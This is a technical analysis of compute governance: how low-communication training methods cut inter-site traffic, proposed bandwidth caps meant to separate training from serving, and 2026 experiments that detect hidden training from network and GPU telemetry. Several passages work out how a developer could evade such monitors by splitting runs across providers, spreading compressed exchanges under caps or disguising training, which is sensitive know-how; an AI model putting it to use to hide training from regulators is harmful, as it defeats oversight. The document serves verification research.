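Plain DiLoCo reduces the total number of bytes but not the peak rate. After H steps without communication, the replicas exchange a full set of parameters at once and sit idle until the exchange finishes. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the replicas send one fragment per step, and each fragment is still exchanged every 24 steps. Replicas can also keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the result a step or two later.

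The total number of bytes is the same as for plain DiLoCo with the same H, so a byte count wouldn't distinguish the two. But the rate differs, and a verifier looking for a burst every H steps would see a low, steady flow instead.

Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the all-reduce between learners. Each learner sends its fragments to a "syncer", a set of ordinary CPU machines that average them, run the outer optimizer and send back the result. The syncer can proceed with a single learner's fragment, though it normally waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.

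When learners synchronise through a syncer on CPU machines, the byte count depends on where it is measured. A learner sends each fragment once, about half of what it would send in a large ring all-reduce. The rest of the exchange takes place between CPU machines, so accelerator counters would miss it. But each learner also copies its whole updated model into host memory after every step, so that the syncer can collect fragments without interrupting training. For a 5-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is 10 gigabytes per step, of which about 0.4 gigabytes goes on to the syncer. A meter on the accelerators' connection to the host would therefore record about 24 times as many bytes as one on the network.

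The Google team also simulated how fast the links between sites would need to be. The table covers a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps and accelerators computing 90% of the time.

| Method | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 183 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit values | 3.0 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit values | 0.75 Gbit/s |

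With 16-bit values, the required speed falls about 61-fold even though H is only 24, because the transfers overlap with computation. The byte volume falls by less, so a verifier who estimated it from the fall in speed would expect too few bytes. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit version raised the loss by only 0.09%. The 2-bit version raised it by 32%, so SparseLoCo probably relies on error feedback for its 2-bit messages.

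The team then tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, using whatever bandwidth was available. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre. Ordinary data parallelism across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a developer planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

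Gossip methods don't require all replicas to agree. In the simplest version, replicas pair up at random and each pair averages its parameters. With eight replicas, one round is expected to reduce the squared distance between the replicas and their overall average to about 43% of its starting value, and repeated rounds shrink it further. NoLoCo applies pairwise gossip to DiLoCo. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues combine pairwise gossip with a global average that runs in the background during the next set of inner steps. In tests on models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, their replicas spent much less time waiting than with DiLoCo, and training progress was comparable or nearly the same.

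In pairwise gossip, a replica sends its parameters once per exchange, about half of what a ring all-reduce requires. Partners change from one exchange to the next. A verifier with a record of senders and receivers would see only separate pairs in any single exchange, and would have to combine records from several exchanges to find the whole group.

### Training over the internet

Developers have used these methods for complete training runs on ordinary internet connections. Synchronising rarely lets accelerators spend more of their time computing. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes four seconds to process and synchronising takes 60 seconds, so accelerators spend 6.25% of their time computing if they synchronise after every batch and 97% if they synchronise every 500 steps.

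After OpenDiLoCo, a 2024 open-source version of the method, some of the same developers trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, H = 100 and 8-bit messages. At its largest, it alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of synchronisation, so the GPUs were computing for 82% of the time. Lidin and colleagues found that the model scored only 32.7% on MMLU, while Meta's older and smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7%. LLaMA-2-7B had twice as much training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about DiLoCo itself.

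Covenant-72B, the compressed run described earlier, did better on both counts. It used H = 30, and each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. A verifier would therefore have needed to keep updating its list of machines throughout the run.

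The "ordinary internet" claim deserves some caution. Lidin and colleagues state that participants stayed within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading one 2-gigabyte message would take 145 seconds and downloading 19 others about ten minutes, far more than 70 seconds. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, but the connections would then be about eight times as fast as stated, closer to those of a data centre than a home.

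Even so, the traffic was small for the amount of computation. In each round, a replica processed 11.8 million tokens, performed about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP and sent 2 gigabytes, or 2.6 billion FLOP per byte. The gradient traffic in Meta's 405B run came to 197,000 FLOP per byte. The two runs differ by a factor of about 13,000, slightly more than in the 10,000-fold example. Infrequent synchronisation accounts for a factor of 30 and compression for a factor of 73. The rest comes from sending each message once instead of passing it round a ring, and from larger batches per replica.

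### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train models in ways that need little gradient traffic to begin with. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and the developer trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the usual way to turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model. One group of accelerators can generate the answers and send the text and scores to a second group, which updates the model and occasionally sends back new parameters.

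Kryś and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning suits slow connections because the accelerators that generate answers don't exchange gradients. In pretraining, every forward pass comes with a backward pass. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a forward pass for each token it generates, so forward passes can easily outnumber backward passes by 1,000 to 1. The accelerators that generate answers also need less memory. A single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

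However, that ratio overstates writing's share of the computation. A backward pass can cover a whole answer at once, while the model needs a separate forward pass to write each token. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every answer, writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer keeps one answer in ten and discards the rest, writing's share rises to 77%. Writing usually takes a larger share of the accelerators' time than of the arithmetic, because producing one token at a time uses the chips inefficiently.

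A meter on a group of GPUs that writes answers with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would record very little outgoing traffic. By a rough calculation, each token takes about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP and adds four bytes, so the group performs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per byte sent, about a million times the ratio for gradients in Meta's run. Received bytes are more informative. With each update, the group receives a new set of parameters, which is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per value. If it writes a million tokens between updates, it performs a million FLOP per byte received, only five times the ratio for gradients.

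Inside the group that writes answers, tensor traffic continues as it would for a model serving users. To an outside observer, the group would look like a small serving cluster whose owner keeps replacing the model. The group that updates the model must still exchange gradients, which a verifier could measure in the usual way. The Commission's rule on synthetic data would presumably also cover the compute used to write answers, including discarded ones.

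The evidence on quality is also thin here. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on scattered machines, seemed to do worse in later tests than the model its developers started from. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause could be a wider problem with reinforcement learning of this kind rather than the use of scattered machines.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix, trains two smaller matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smaller ones could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The developer then trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the replicas exchange gradients only for those. This resembles low-rank gradient compression, but there is no approximation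 error to correct because the developer trains only the small matrices.

With 16 columns in every addition, Llama 3.1 405B would have about 620 million trainable numbers, or 0.15% of its parameters. In Meta's main configuration, gradient traffic would fall about 650-fold, from 12.7 gigabytes per GPU per step to about 20 megabytes. The arithmetic would fall by only about a third, because the accelerators would skip the gradients of the frozen weights but still run every token through the full model and pass corrections back through it. Tensor and pipeline traffic would stay about the same.

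LoRA's low-rank update can change how a model behaves and teach it a limited amount, but the developer needs a capable model to start from, so LoRA is a poor way to hide a large pretraining run. It matters more for rules about modifying existing models, because someone could do a lot of fine-tuning on scattered machines with very little traffic between them.

### How much this weakens the measure

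Kryś and colleagues describe a risk called compute structuring, in which a developer splits one run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. In the eight-site version of Meta's run, each site would perform 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold, while the whole run would total almost four times the threshold. Monitoring how much data each site sends, and to which internet addresses, might reveal that the sites are part of the same run, but the providers would have to share that information. A developer could also vary the time between exchanges to hide the pattern. Experiments have tested whether DiLoCo traffic is detectable inside a cluster, but between sites, volume alone would give a verifier very little evidence.

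Frontier developers probably could not switch to these methods easily. Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, and performed about as well as a Meta model from 2023. The controlled comparisons only cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that smaller groups discover. They also say it is an open question whether anyone can reduce communication in tensor and pipeline parallelism as DiLoCo did in data parallelism. Until someone does, each site needs enough closely connected accelerators to hold and train a full copy of the model. Low-communication training also doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so controls on chip sales would still work.

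But a large company might want these methods for reasons unrelated to avoiding rules. Kryś and colleagues report that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and they expect power shortages to lead others to do the same. The Google team's main goal was to cope with broken hardware. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time. This rose to 88% with eight learners and 93% with 16.

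## Calculated traffic limits that would separate training from inference

Infrequent, compressed synchronisation can in theory cut the traffic between groups of accelerators 10,000-fold, but training would still need more traffic than serving a text model to its users, because prompts and answers take up only a few bytes per token. A regulator could therefore go beyond measuring traffic and cap it at a level that allows serving but very little training. The two most detailed proposals set caps that differ by a factor of a thousand.

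### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip may connect only to the others in its pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

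A looser alternative is to cap the number of chips that may connect, at a level a regulator could raise or lower. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them. To enforce the cap, manufacturers could have chips encrypt everything they send, and the regulator could limit who gets the keys.

Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a fixed set needs some secure way to admit replacements. An attacker would also need to compromise only a few devices, which could carry averaged gradients from one pod to another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits in the near term and weaken as distributed training improves. It recommends them only alongside measures that track total compute.

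### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

O'Gara and colleagues left open how big a pod should be and how slow its outside link should be. Scher and Thiergart worked through an example with a version of the idea that doesn't need new chips. Special network equipment would connect each pod to the outside through a physical switch with a slow setting and a fast one. Inspectors could check the switch in person and with cameras, without seeing any code, data or weights.

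Their pod has 128 H100s, the number that held one replica of Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's main configuration. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives about 810 gigabytes per step at two bytes per value. A step takes 6.2 seconds, which comes to 131 GB/s in each direction. (This assumes that a central server does the adding. A ring would need almost twice as much.)

The estimate for serving starts from Meta's figure of about 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs and scales it to 40,000 for the pod. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the pod receives 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as serving.

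They then allow for a developer who synchronises 100 times less often and compresses each message 100-fold.

| Traffic across the boundary of a 128-GPU pod | Per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB |
| Training with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB |
| Proposed cap (1 megabit per second) | 125 KB |
| Serving: reading prompts | 85 KB |
| Serving: writing answers | 17 KB |

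The cap leaves inference about 50% headroom and would slow the low-communication run about 105-fold. The computing in Meta's run would take 67 days at 6.2 seconds per step, but 19 years under the cap. The 10,000-fold allowance for evasion is also fairly generous, since Covenant-72B's settings multiply to about 2,200.

But a developer could keep the chips running at full speed and synchronise even less often. Under this cap, a pod could exchange one compressed update about every 10,500 steps. This would make the model worse instead of making the run longer, and nobody has measured how much worse. The original DiLoCo study tested intervals of up to 2,000 steps.

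### The pipeline check

Pods could also share a training run by each holding different layers of the model. Scher and Thiergart consider a model 128 times as deep as Llama, split into 128 pipeline stages with one per pod. To favour the developer, they make it only 5,000 values wide. Each token's activations are then 10,000 bytes, so the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times the compressed rate.

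This comparison overstates the cap's effect. If each pod's share of the deeper model needs as much arithmetic per token as the whole of Llama, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without a cap. But a middle pod has to send corrections back as well as activations forward, which halves the capped rate to 625 tokens per second. With both adjustments, the cap slows the run about 32-fold. Without compression, the slowdown would be about 3,200-fold, so the result depends mostly on how far a developer can compress activations.

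Scher and Thiergart present their numbers as an illustration and list several reasons the numbers could be wrong. They extrapolated serving speed from 16 GPUs, though larger pods may serve more tokens per GPU. They also left out images, and future training methods may need less communication. A hidden transmitter running at 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could also be enough for distributed training, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

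Serving already needs more bandwidth than Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the throughput of DeepSeek-R1 at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate and two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs would need 1.4 MB/s, 11 times the cap. This also exceeds the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for their own small cluster. Faster chips also produce gradients faster, so the gap between training and serving remains, but a regulator would have to recalculate the cap for each generation of hardware.

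### A looser cap with more restrictions

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping traffic for a pod of 72 GPUs at 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. The company's design is untested, and a language model generated the estimates behind it. The formulas are published, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

Each pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack, with just enough memory and storage to serve a model of about 6 trillion parameters. A router sends each incoming request to one of at least 100 pods, chosen at random. Pods can't contact each other directly. If a model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod has to do it and send back the result as a new request.

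The design targets developers who want to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times larger than the pods can serve. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take at least 480 terabytes of memory during training. A rack has 30.5 terabytes, including the memory attached to its CPUs, so a single replica has to span 16 racks as a pipeline.

- Each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back, at about 33 kilobytes each. That is roughly 1 megabyte per token.
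- Without a cap, the training would run at 12,000 tokens per second for each rack. Every rack would need about 12 GB/s of incoming traffic, 94 times the cap.
- The router delivers each message to a random rack, and only one in 16 holds the right stage. On average, the developer has to send everything 16 times, which brings the slowdown to about 1,500-fold.
- Compressing the activations fourfold reduces this to about 375-fold, which the company rounds down to "at least 350". The published evidence for such compression comes from fine-tuning models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

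The router accounts for a factor of 16 in the slowdown. If the owner could choose which racks sit behind it, they could fill a whole group with copies of the same stage. Random delivery within the group would then do no harm, and the slowdown would fall to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign racks at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheating developer would need at least 30 hours to move a rack's share of the model through the capped link.

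The slowdown is also less severe for smaller models. For a model that is only twice the size of those the pods can serve but has the same width as the larger model, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 75-fold.

### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Both proposals start with the number of tokens a fully loaded pod can read and assume a model that does about the same amount of arithmetic per token. The table breaks down the difference.

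| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Allowance for encryption and formatting | none | 3-fold | 3 |
| Allowance for image-heavy requests | none | 11-fold | 11 |
| Headroom above the estimate | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4 |
| Cap | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

The first row results from chips that are faster and run closer to their peak speed. The other rows reflect choices about which kinds of serving to allow and how much slack to leave.

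Lucid Computing can use the looser cap because it also relies on the memory limit and the router. Neither helps much against a model that fits in one rack. If a developer trained a 405-billion-parameter model on these racks with the 10,000-fold traffic reduction from Scher and Thiergart's example, each rack would finish a step in about 1.1 seconds and need 73 MB/s for its exchanges, well under the cap. Random delivery would cause little trouble because every rack holds the whole model and can use the same averaged update. A hundred racks could reach the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in about two weeks.

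That calculation is optimistic for the developer because it assumes that averaged updates compress as well as single ones and that the model tolerates 100 replicas. With Covenant-72B's milder settings, the exchanges would need about 335 MB/s and the cap would slow training about threefold, which is still far less than 350-fold. Lucid Computing says that models small enough for one pod are outside the threat it modelled. It also says that the cap and router would stop several pods from training such a model efficiently, but the arithmetic doesn't support this.

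A rack can also train alone, without exchanging gradients with other racks. At the speed the company assumes, one rack would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU threshold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found by simulation that many small clusters could together exceed existing compute thresholds. Rahman favours chip registries and memory limits over bandwidth caps.

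### Images, video and loading the model

All of these caps assume that serving needs little traffic across the pod's boundary. That holds for text, but images contain more data. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a model generate one 1,024-by-1,024 image every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s, more than five times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest for 128 GPUs. Short videos produced less traffic because the model took much longer to generate each one.

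A pod also has to receive a model before serving it. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Even at 1 gigabit per second, a 6-terabyte model would take 13 hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly switching to the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the 405B model would load in 16 seconds.

A developer could use the same opening to exchange updates, but a replica would take almost 28,000 steps between openings. If inspectors kept each opening short, these exchanges would add little to what the slow link already allowed. As another safeguard, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server trusted by the verifier receive and check the weights before passing them on.

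### Moving attention state between machines

The way companies now serve models is the bigger problem for the assumption. Reading a prompt (prefill) takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing an answer (decode) depends more on memory speed, so many companies use separate machines for each. The prefill machine then has to send the KV cache (the keys and values computed for the prompt) to the decode machine.

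*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) reports that the KV cache for Llama 3.1 70B takes up 320 kibibytes per token. That is about 80,000 times the size of the token as text. At that rate, the cache for a context of 64,000 tokens takes up 21 gigabytes.

Coding agents make the problem worse because they keep adding small amounts to a long context. In one trace of 4,300 sessions, the median step had a context of 66,700 tokens, of which 1,100 were new. If the decode machine that handled the last step is busy, the next step may go to another one, and the whole cache has to be transferred there. From prefill times measured on four H100s, Yoon and Yu calculate that such a transfer needs a median of 28.6 GB/s per GPU during prompt processing. Ordinary data-parallel training in Scher and Thiergart's example needs about 1 GB/s per GPU. The average over a day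 would be lower for the agents, since not every step changes machines. In a modelled replay where the software tried to keep each session on the same machine, 7.6% of steps still had to fetch their cache from elsewhere.

Newer models need much less. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast servers with eight H200 GPUs produced cache data from 32,000-token prompts. Hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers use methods that need less computation and have a small, bounded memory.

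| Model | Type | Cache produced per eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Full attention | 59.9 Gbit/s |
| Qwen3-235B | Full attention | 33.4 Gbit/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 8.3 Gbit/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 4.7 Gbit/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 2.6 Gbit/s |

At these rates, 512 GPUs reading prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send 3.8 terabits per second, which in practice confines prefill and decode to one data centre. With hybrid models, companies could put the two phases in different data centres. For a trillion-parameter hybrid model, the researchers estimated that 32 prefill GPUs would send about 13 gigabits per second, easily within the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

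The saving helps network engineers but makes a regulator's job harder. Thirteen gigabits per second from 32 GPUs is about 51 MB/s per GPU, roughly 500 times what each GPU needs for low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's example. A cap high enough to allow this kind of serving would therefore also allow low-communication training.

One solution is to keep both phases in the same pod, so that only text crosses the boundary. The owner could then no longer shift work between data centres or use different chips for each phase. Random routing would also increase computation, because a conversation's next request might go to a pod that doesn't have its stored cache. Without the cache, the median coding step in that trace would require reading about 60 times as many tokens. Lucid Computing's traffic estimate includes the extra text, but the owner would still have to pay for the computation.

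Separate caps on sent and received traffic might also work. A prefill pod sends a lot and receives little, and a decode pod does the reverse, while ordinary training needs to do a lot of both. However, the system in *Prefill-as-a-Service* also moves stored caches between clusters when there is bandwidth to spare, which may require generous limits both ways.

### Rate caps and byte budgets

A rate cap limits how fast a pod can send data, while a byte budget limits how much it can send over a longer period. The difference is partly one of degree, since Lucid Computing's cap is averaged over a minute and so works like a budget of 7.5 gigabytes per minute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use both, with a rate limit of 1 MB/s and an alarm at 2 gigabytes in an hour.

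For low-communication training, total traffic matters more than transfer speed, because a developer can spread each exchange over many steps. The table converts three limits into monthly totals. The last column shows how often 128 H100s could exchange an update of the 405B model, compressed 100-fold, while training at full speed.

| Limit per pod | Total over 30 days | Steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
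| 1 megabit per second | 324 GB | 10,500 |
| 2 gigabytes per hour | 1.4 TB | 2,400 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 324 TB | 10 |

A budget of 324 gigabytes a month would therefore restrict this kind of training about as much as the strictest rate cap. It would also be easier to check, since a verifier would need to read a trustworthy running total only at the start and end of the month. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled traffic every 15 seconds and warn that a developer could send bursts between samples. The rate alarm would miss those bursts, but the running total would include them.

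Budgets can also set separate limits for sent and received bytes. Loading a model counts only against the limit on received bytes, so the limit on sent bytes can stay small. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, a pod generating answers nonstop sends about 44 gigabytes a month, enough for five compressed updates.

A rate cap is better than a monthly allowance at stopping training as it happens. A pod with a fast link can use up a month's allowance in seconds, and the verifier may not find out until the next reading. A rate cap also never runs out, so a company with an unexpectedly busy month wouldn't have to stop serving its users. But the total traffic it permits keeps growing for as long as the pod runs, which helps a developer who is willing to wait. Only a lifetime budget would prevent that, and it would eventually stop honest developers from serving users too.

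## Experiments that detect training from traffic and telemetry

In 2026, researchers published two experiments on whether a monitor can tell training from other work using readings from real GPUs. One measured traffic between two servers. The other used power, memory and PCIe readings from single machines. Both detected most of the training they looked for, but neither estimated the size of a training run, which the legal thresholds depend on.

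### Two servers and a byte counter

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used the four-GPU cluster described earlier, which had no NVLink and connected its two servers with 100-gigabit Ethernet. A program on each server recorded the network and PCIe counters every 15 seconds. The researchers mostly worked with five-minute averages of about 20 samples each.

For training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and also fine-tuned a small mixture-of-experts model, both with full sharding across all four GPUs. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights produces the same kind of gradient traffic as pretraining. For serving, they ran Llama 2 70B on one server, so little more than requests and answers had to cross the Ethernet link. They also generated images and short videos.

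| Workload | Traffic between servers | The same rate kept up for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB/s on average | 3.6–11 TB |
| Serving text | About 10 KB/s on average | 36 MB |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB/s | 2.5 GB |

Training sent roughly 100,000 times as much data as text serving. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value, the ring formula predicts that each server sends about 36 GB per step. The servers sent their training data in short bursts at close to the link's full speed, with gaps between them, and the 15-second samples averaged these into an apparently steady rate of about 2 GB/s.

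Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade their own monitor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, letting each server train alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Traffic was zero most of the time, with occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s. If those spikes are five-minute averages like the other readings, each spike carried 45 to 60 gigabytes, so the whole run contained about two exchanges.

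The monitor still flagged the run because the spikes were far above its 1 MB/s limit and a single exchange transferred more than 20 times the hourly limit of 2 GB.

### Why an hourly total makes a steadier alarm

Sarbakysh and Moskvin found the hourly total much more reliable than the momentary rate, which can miss bursts between samples. At full speed, the Ethernet link could carry a 16-gigabyte update in about 1.3 seconds. A harmless spike that coincides with a sample can also set off a rate alarm, but one small spike hardly changes an hourly total.

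(A monitor can avoid the gap between samples by subtracting each reading of a running byte counter from the next. That gives the true average over the 15 seconds, including any burst.)

The hourly alarm could flag honest users too. Its threshold of 2 GB per hour is an average of 556 KB/s, so a server that generated images at 700 KB/s for a full hour would set it off, even though its traffic stayed below the 1 MB/s rate limit. Loading a model also exceeded that limit and would need an exemption.

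A more careful developer could probably have evaded both alarms. The DiLoCo exchanges were evidently uncompressed. With the compression settings from Covenant-72B, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 220 megabytes. Each server could send nine of these per hour and stay under 2 gigabytes, and spreading each one over four minutes would keep the rate below 1 MB/s. The same hourly limit is much stricter for a large model, as the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B showed.

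Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their DiLoCo attempt as naive and list many other limitations. Their models fit on one or two GPUs, while production systems spread a model over dozens. They chose the alarm levels partly by looking at graphs of their own runs, so catching those runs was not an independent test. They didn't test reinforcement learning or LoRA, both of which could need much less traffic between servers. They also left out non-AI work such as weather simulation, which might exchange enough data to cause false alarms.

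NVLink would have changed the traffic inside each server more than the traffic between servers, so its absence matters less for the comparison in the table. The larger problem is that the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The software also monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would have missed data sent over a separate management network.

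### Putting the limit in separate hardware

Putting the limit in a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processors, takes it out of the operator's software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a prototype of this in 2026. It limits bandwidth for each tray, a unit that slides into a rack and holds a few GPUs. They consider the prototype a success but give no measurements from it, so it is weak evidence about where to set a limit or how well one withstands evasion. Lucid Computing also plans a prototype of its traffic cap and wants outsiders to attack it on a partner's cluster.

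Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports measurements for a more demanding task, hashing everything that crosses a 400-gigabit link. Using the faster of the hash functions tested, a server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 4,096 bytes or larger, but not when they were 64 bytes. The DPU's built-in accelerator levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice.

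This isn't evidence against a bandwidth limiter on the same card, which only has to count and delay packets, but it does show how many fewer resources counting needs than hashing. At full speed with 1,500-byte packets, a 400-gigabit link carries about 32 million packets per second. Amodo wants hashes of at least 16 bytes to avoid accidental matches, so a log with one hash per packet would grow by half a gigabyte per second for each link. A byte counter produces one eight-byte number each time someone reads it.

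### A classifier using power, memory and PCIe readings

The second experiment covered many more kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to decide whether a GPU was training a model. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The workloads included ordinary training, disguised training, serving, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The paper's text gives 162 distinct workloads, but its table of categories adds up to 149.

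Once a second, the monitor read nine signals through NVML:

- how busy the GPU and its memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- two clock speeds
- the rates of data sent and received over PCIe.

These readings don't noticeably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compare them with the detailed performance counters in an earlier system called WAVE, which added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

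The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It classified windows of readings, usually 30 seconds long, with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training, but also flagged 3.1% of those that didn't. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

It needed data on how the readings changed over time. In a separate test on one type of H100, Rahman and Tajdari calculated how much arithmetic different programs did for each byte they moved to or from the GPU's own memory. Of 286 non-training configurations, 101 fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt, for instance, can be almost indistinguishable from training by this measure.

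### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The 20 families of disguise broadly involved changing how busy the GPU appeared, using less memory, or mixing training with permitted work. In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier from the previous round.

The most informative test left one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data, then checked whether the classifier could detect it. On average, the classifier caught 95.2% of unfamiliar disguises designed without access to it. Its lowest detection rate was 43%, for LoRA fine-tuning by an evader who had inspected the classifier.

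The classifier did best on the four families that spread training over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of each. This result is encouraging for regulators because large runs always use many GPUs. However, before being tested on each family, the classifier had trained on the other three, which were fairly similar. A version trained on no disguises caught between 72% and 100% of the disguised multi-GPU runs. Every run also used a single server with at most eight GPUs, so none produced gradient traffic between servers.

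Like the two-server monitor, this one relies on readings that the operator hasn't altered. An outside meter can help. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its power readings with the GPU's own. Some disguises made the CPU work hard, and the power this used showed up in the plug's readings but not in the GPU's.

### What traffic added to the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier never received a count of NVLink bytes, because none of its nine signals measures NVLink. They still say that it learned to recognise NVLink traffic from all-gathers and reduce-scatters, and they give this as one reason multi-GPU training is hard to hide. They also list NVLink throughput among the additional signals that a future monitor could use.

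The classifier may have picked up NVLink traffic indirectly. GPUs use less power while waiting for data, so regular exchanges could leave a pattern in the power readings. But with one reading per second, the classifier would miss many short exchanges, and nobody has tested whether it relied on such a pattern.

It did have PCIe readings, but those would have missed most of the gradient traffic on servers where NVLink connected the GPUs. On a machine with two RTX 5090s, which have no NVLink, gradients would have crossed PCIe.

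The classifier calculated 166 quantities, such as averages and ranges, from each window. About a sixth came from PCIe, and most of the rest came from power, memory, clock speeds and GPU activity. Rahman and Tajdari used power, memory and GPU activity to look for repeating patterns, but not PCIe. They didn't report how removing a signal changed accuracy.

Their results show that a monitor can detect training without NVLink or network counters, but not how much the PCIe readings helped. Retraining the classifier on the existing data without those readings would measure their contribution. Finding out what NVLink counters would add requires new runs.

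Rahman and Tajdari rely more on power. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass, and a developer can't avoid using that energy without giving up the training. But a meter measures energy per second, and a GPU running inference can draw as much power by processing three times as many tokens per second. The energy difference therefore distinguishes training from inference only if the monitor knows how many tokens the GPU processed.

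### Detecting training and estimating its size

Whether a GPU is training is a yes-or-no question. At 2 GB/s, ordinary training would use up Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hourly allowance in about one second, whether the run lasted an hour or a year.

Even the full byte count wouldn't determine the size of the training run without the number of tokens per step. By the ring formula, each server should have sent about 14 terabytes over the experiment's 400 training steps. That figure is the same whether each GPU processed 2,048 tokens per step in one portion, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or eight times as many tokens, for about eight times the FLOP.

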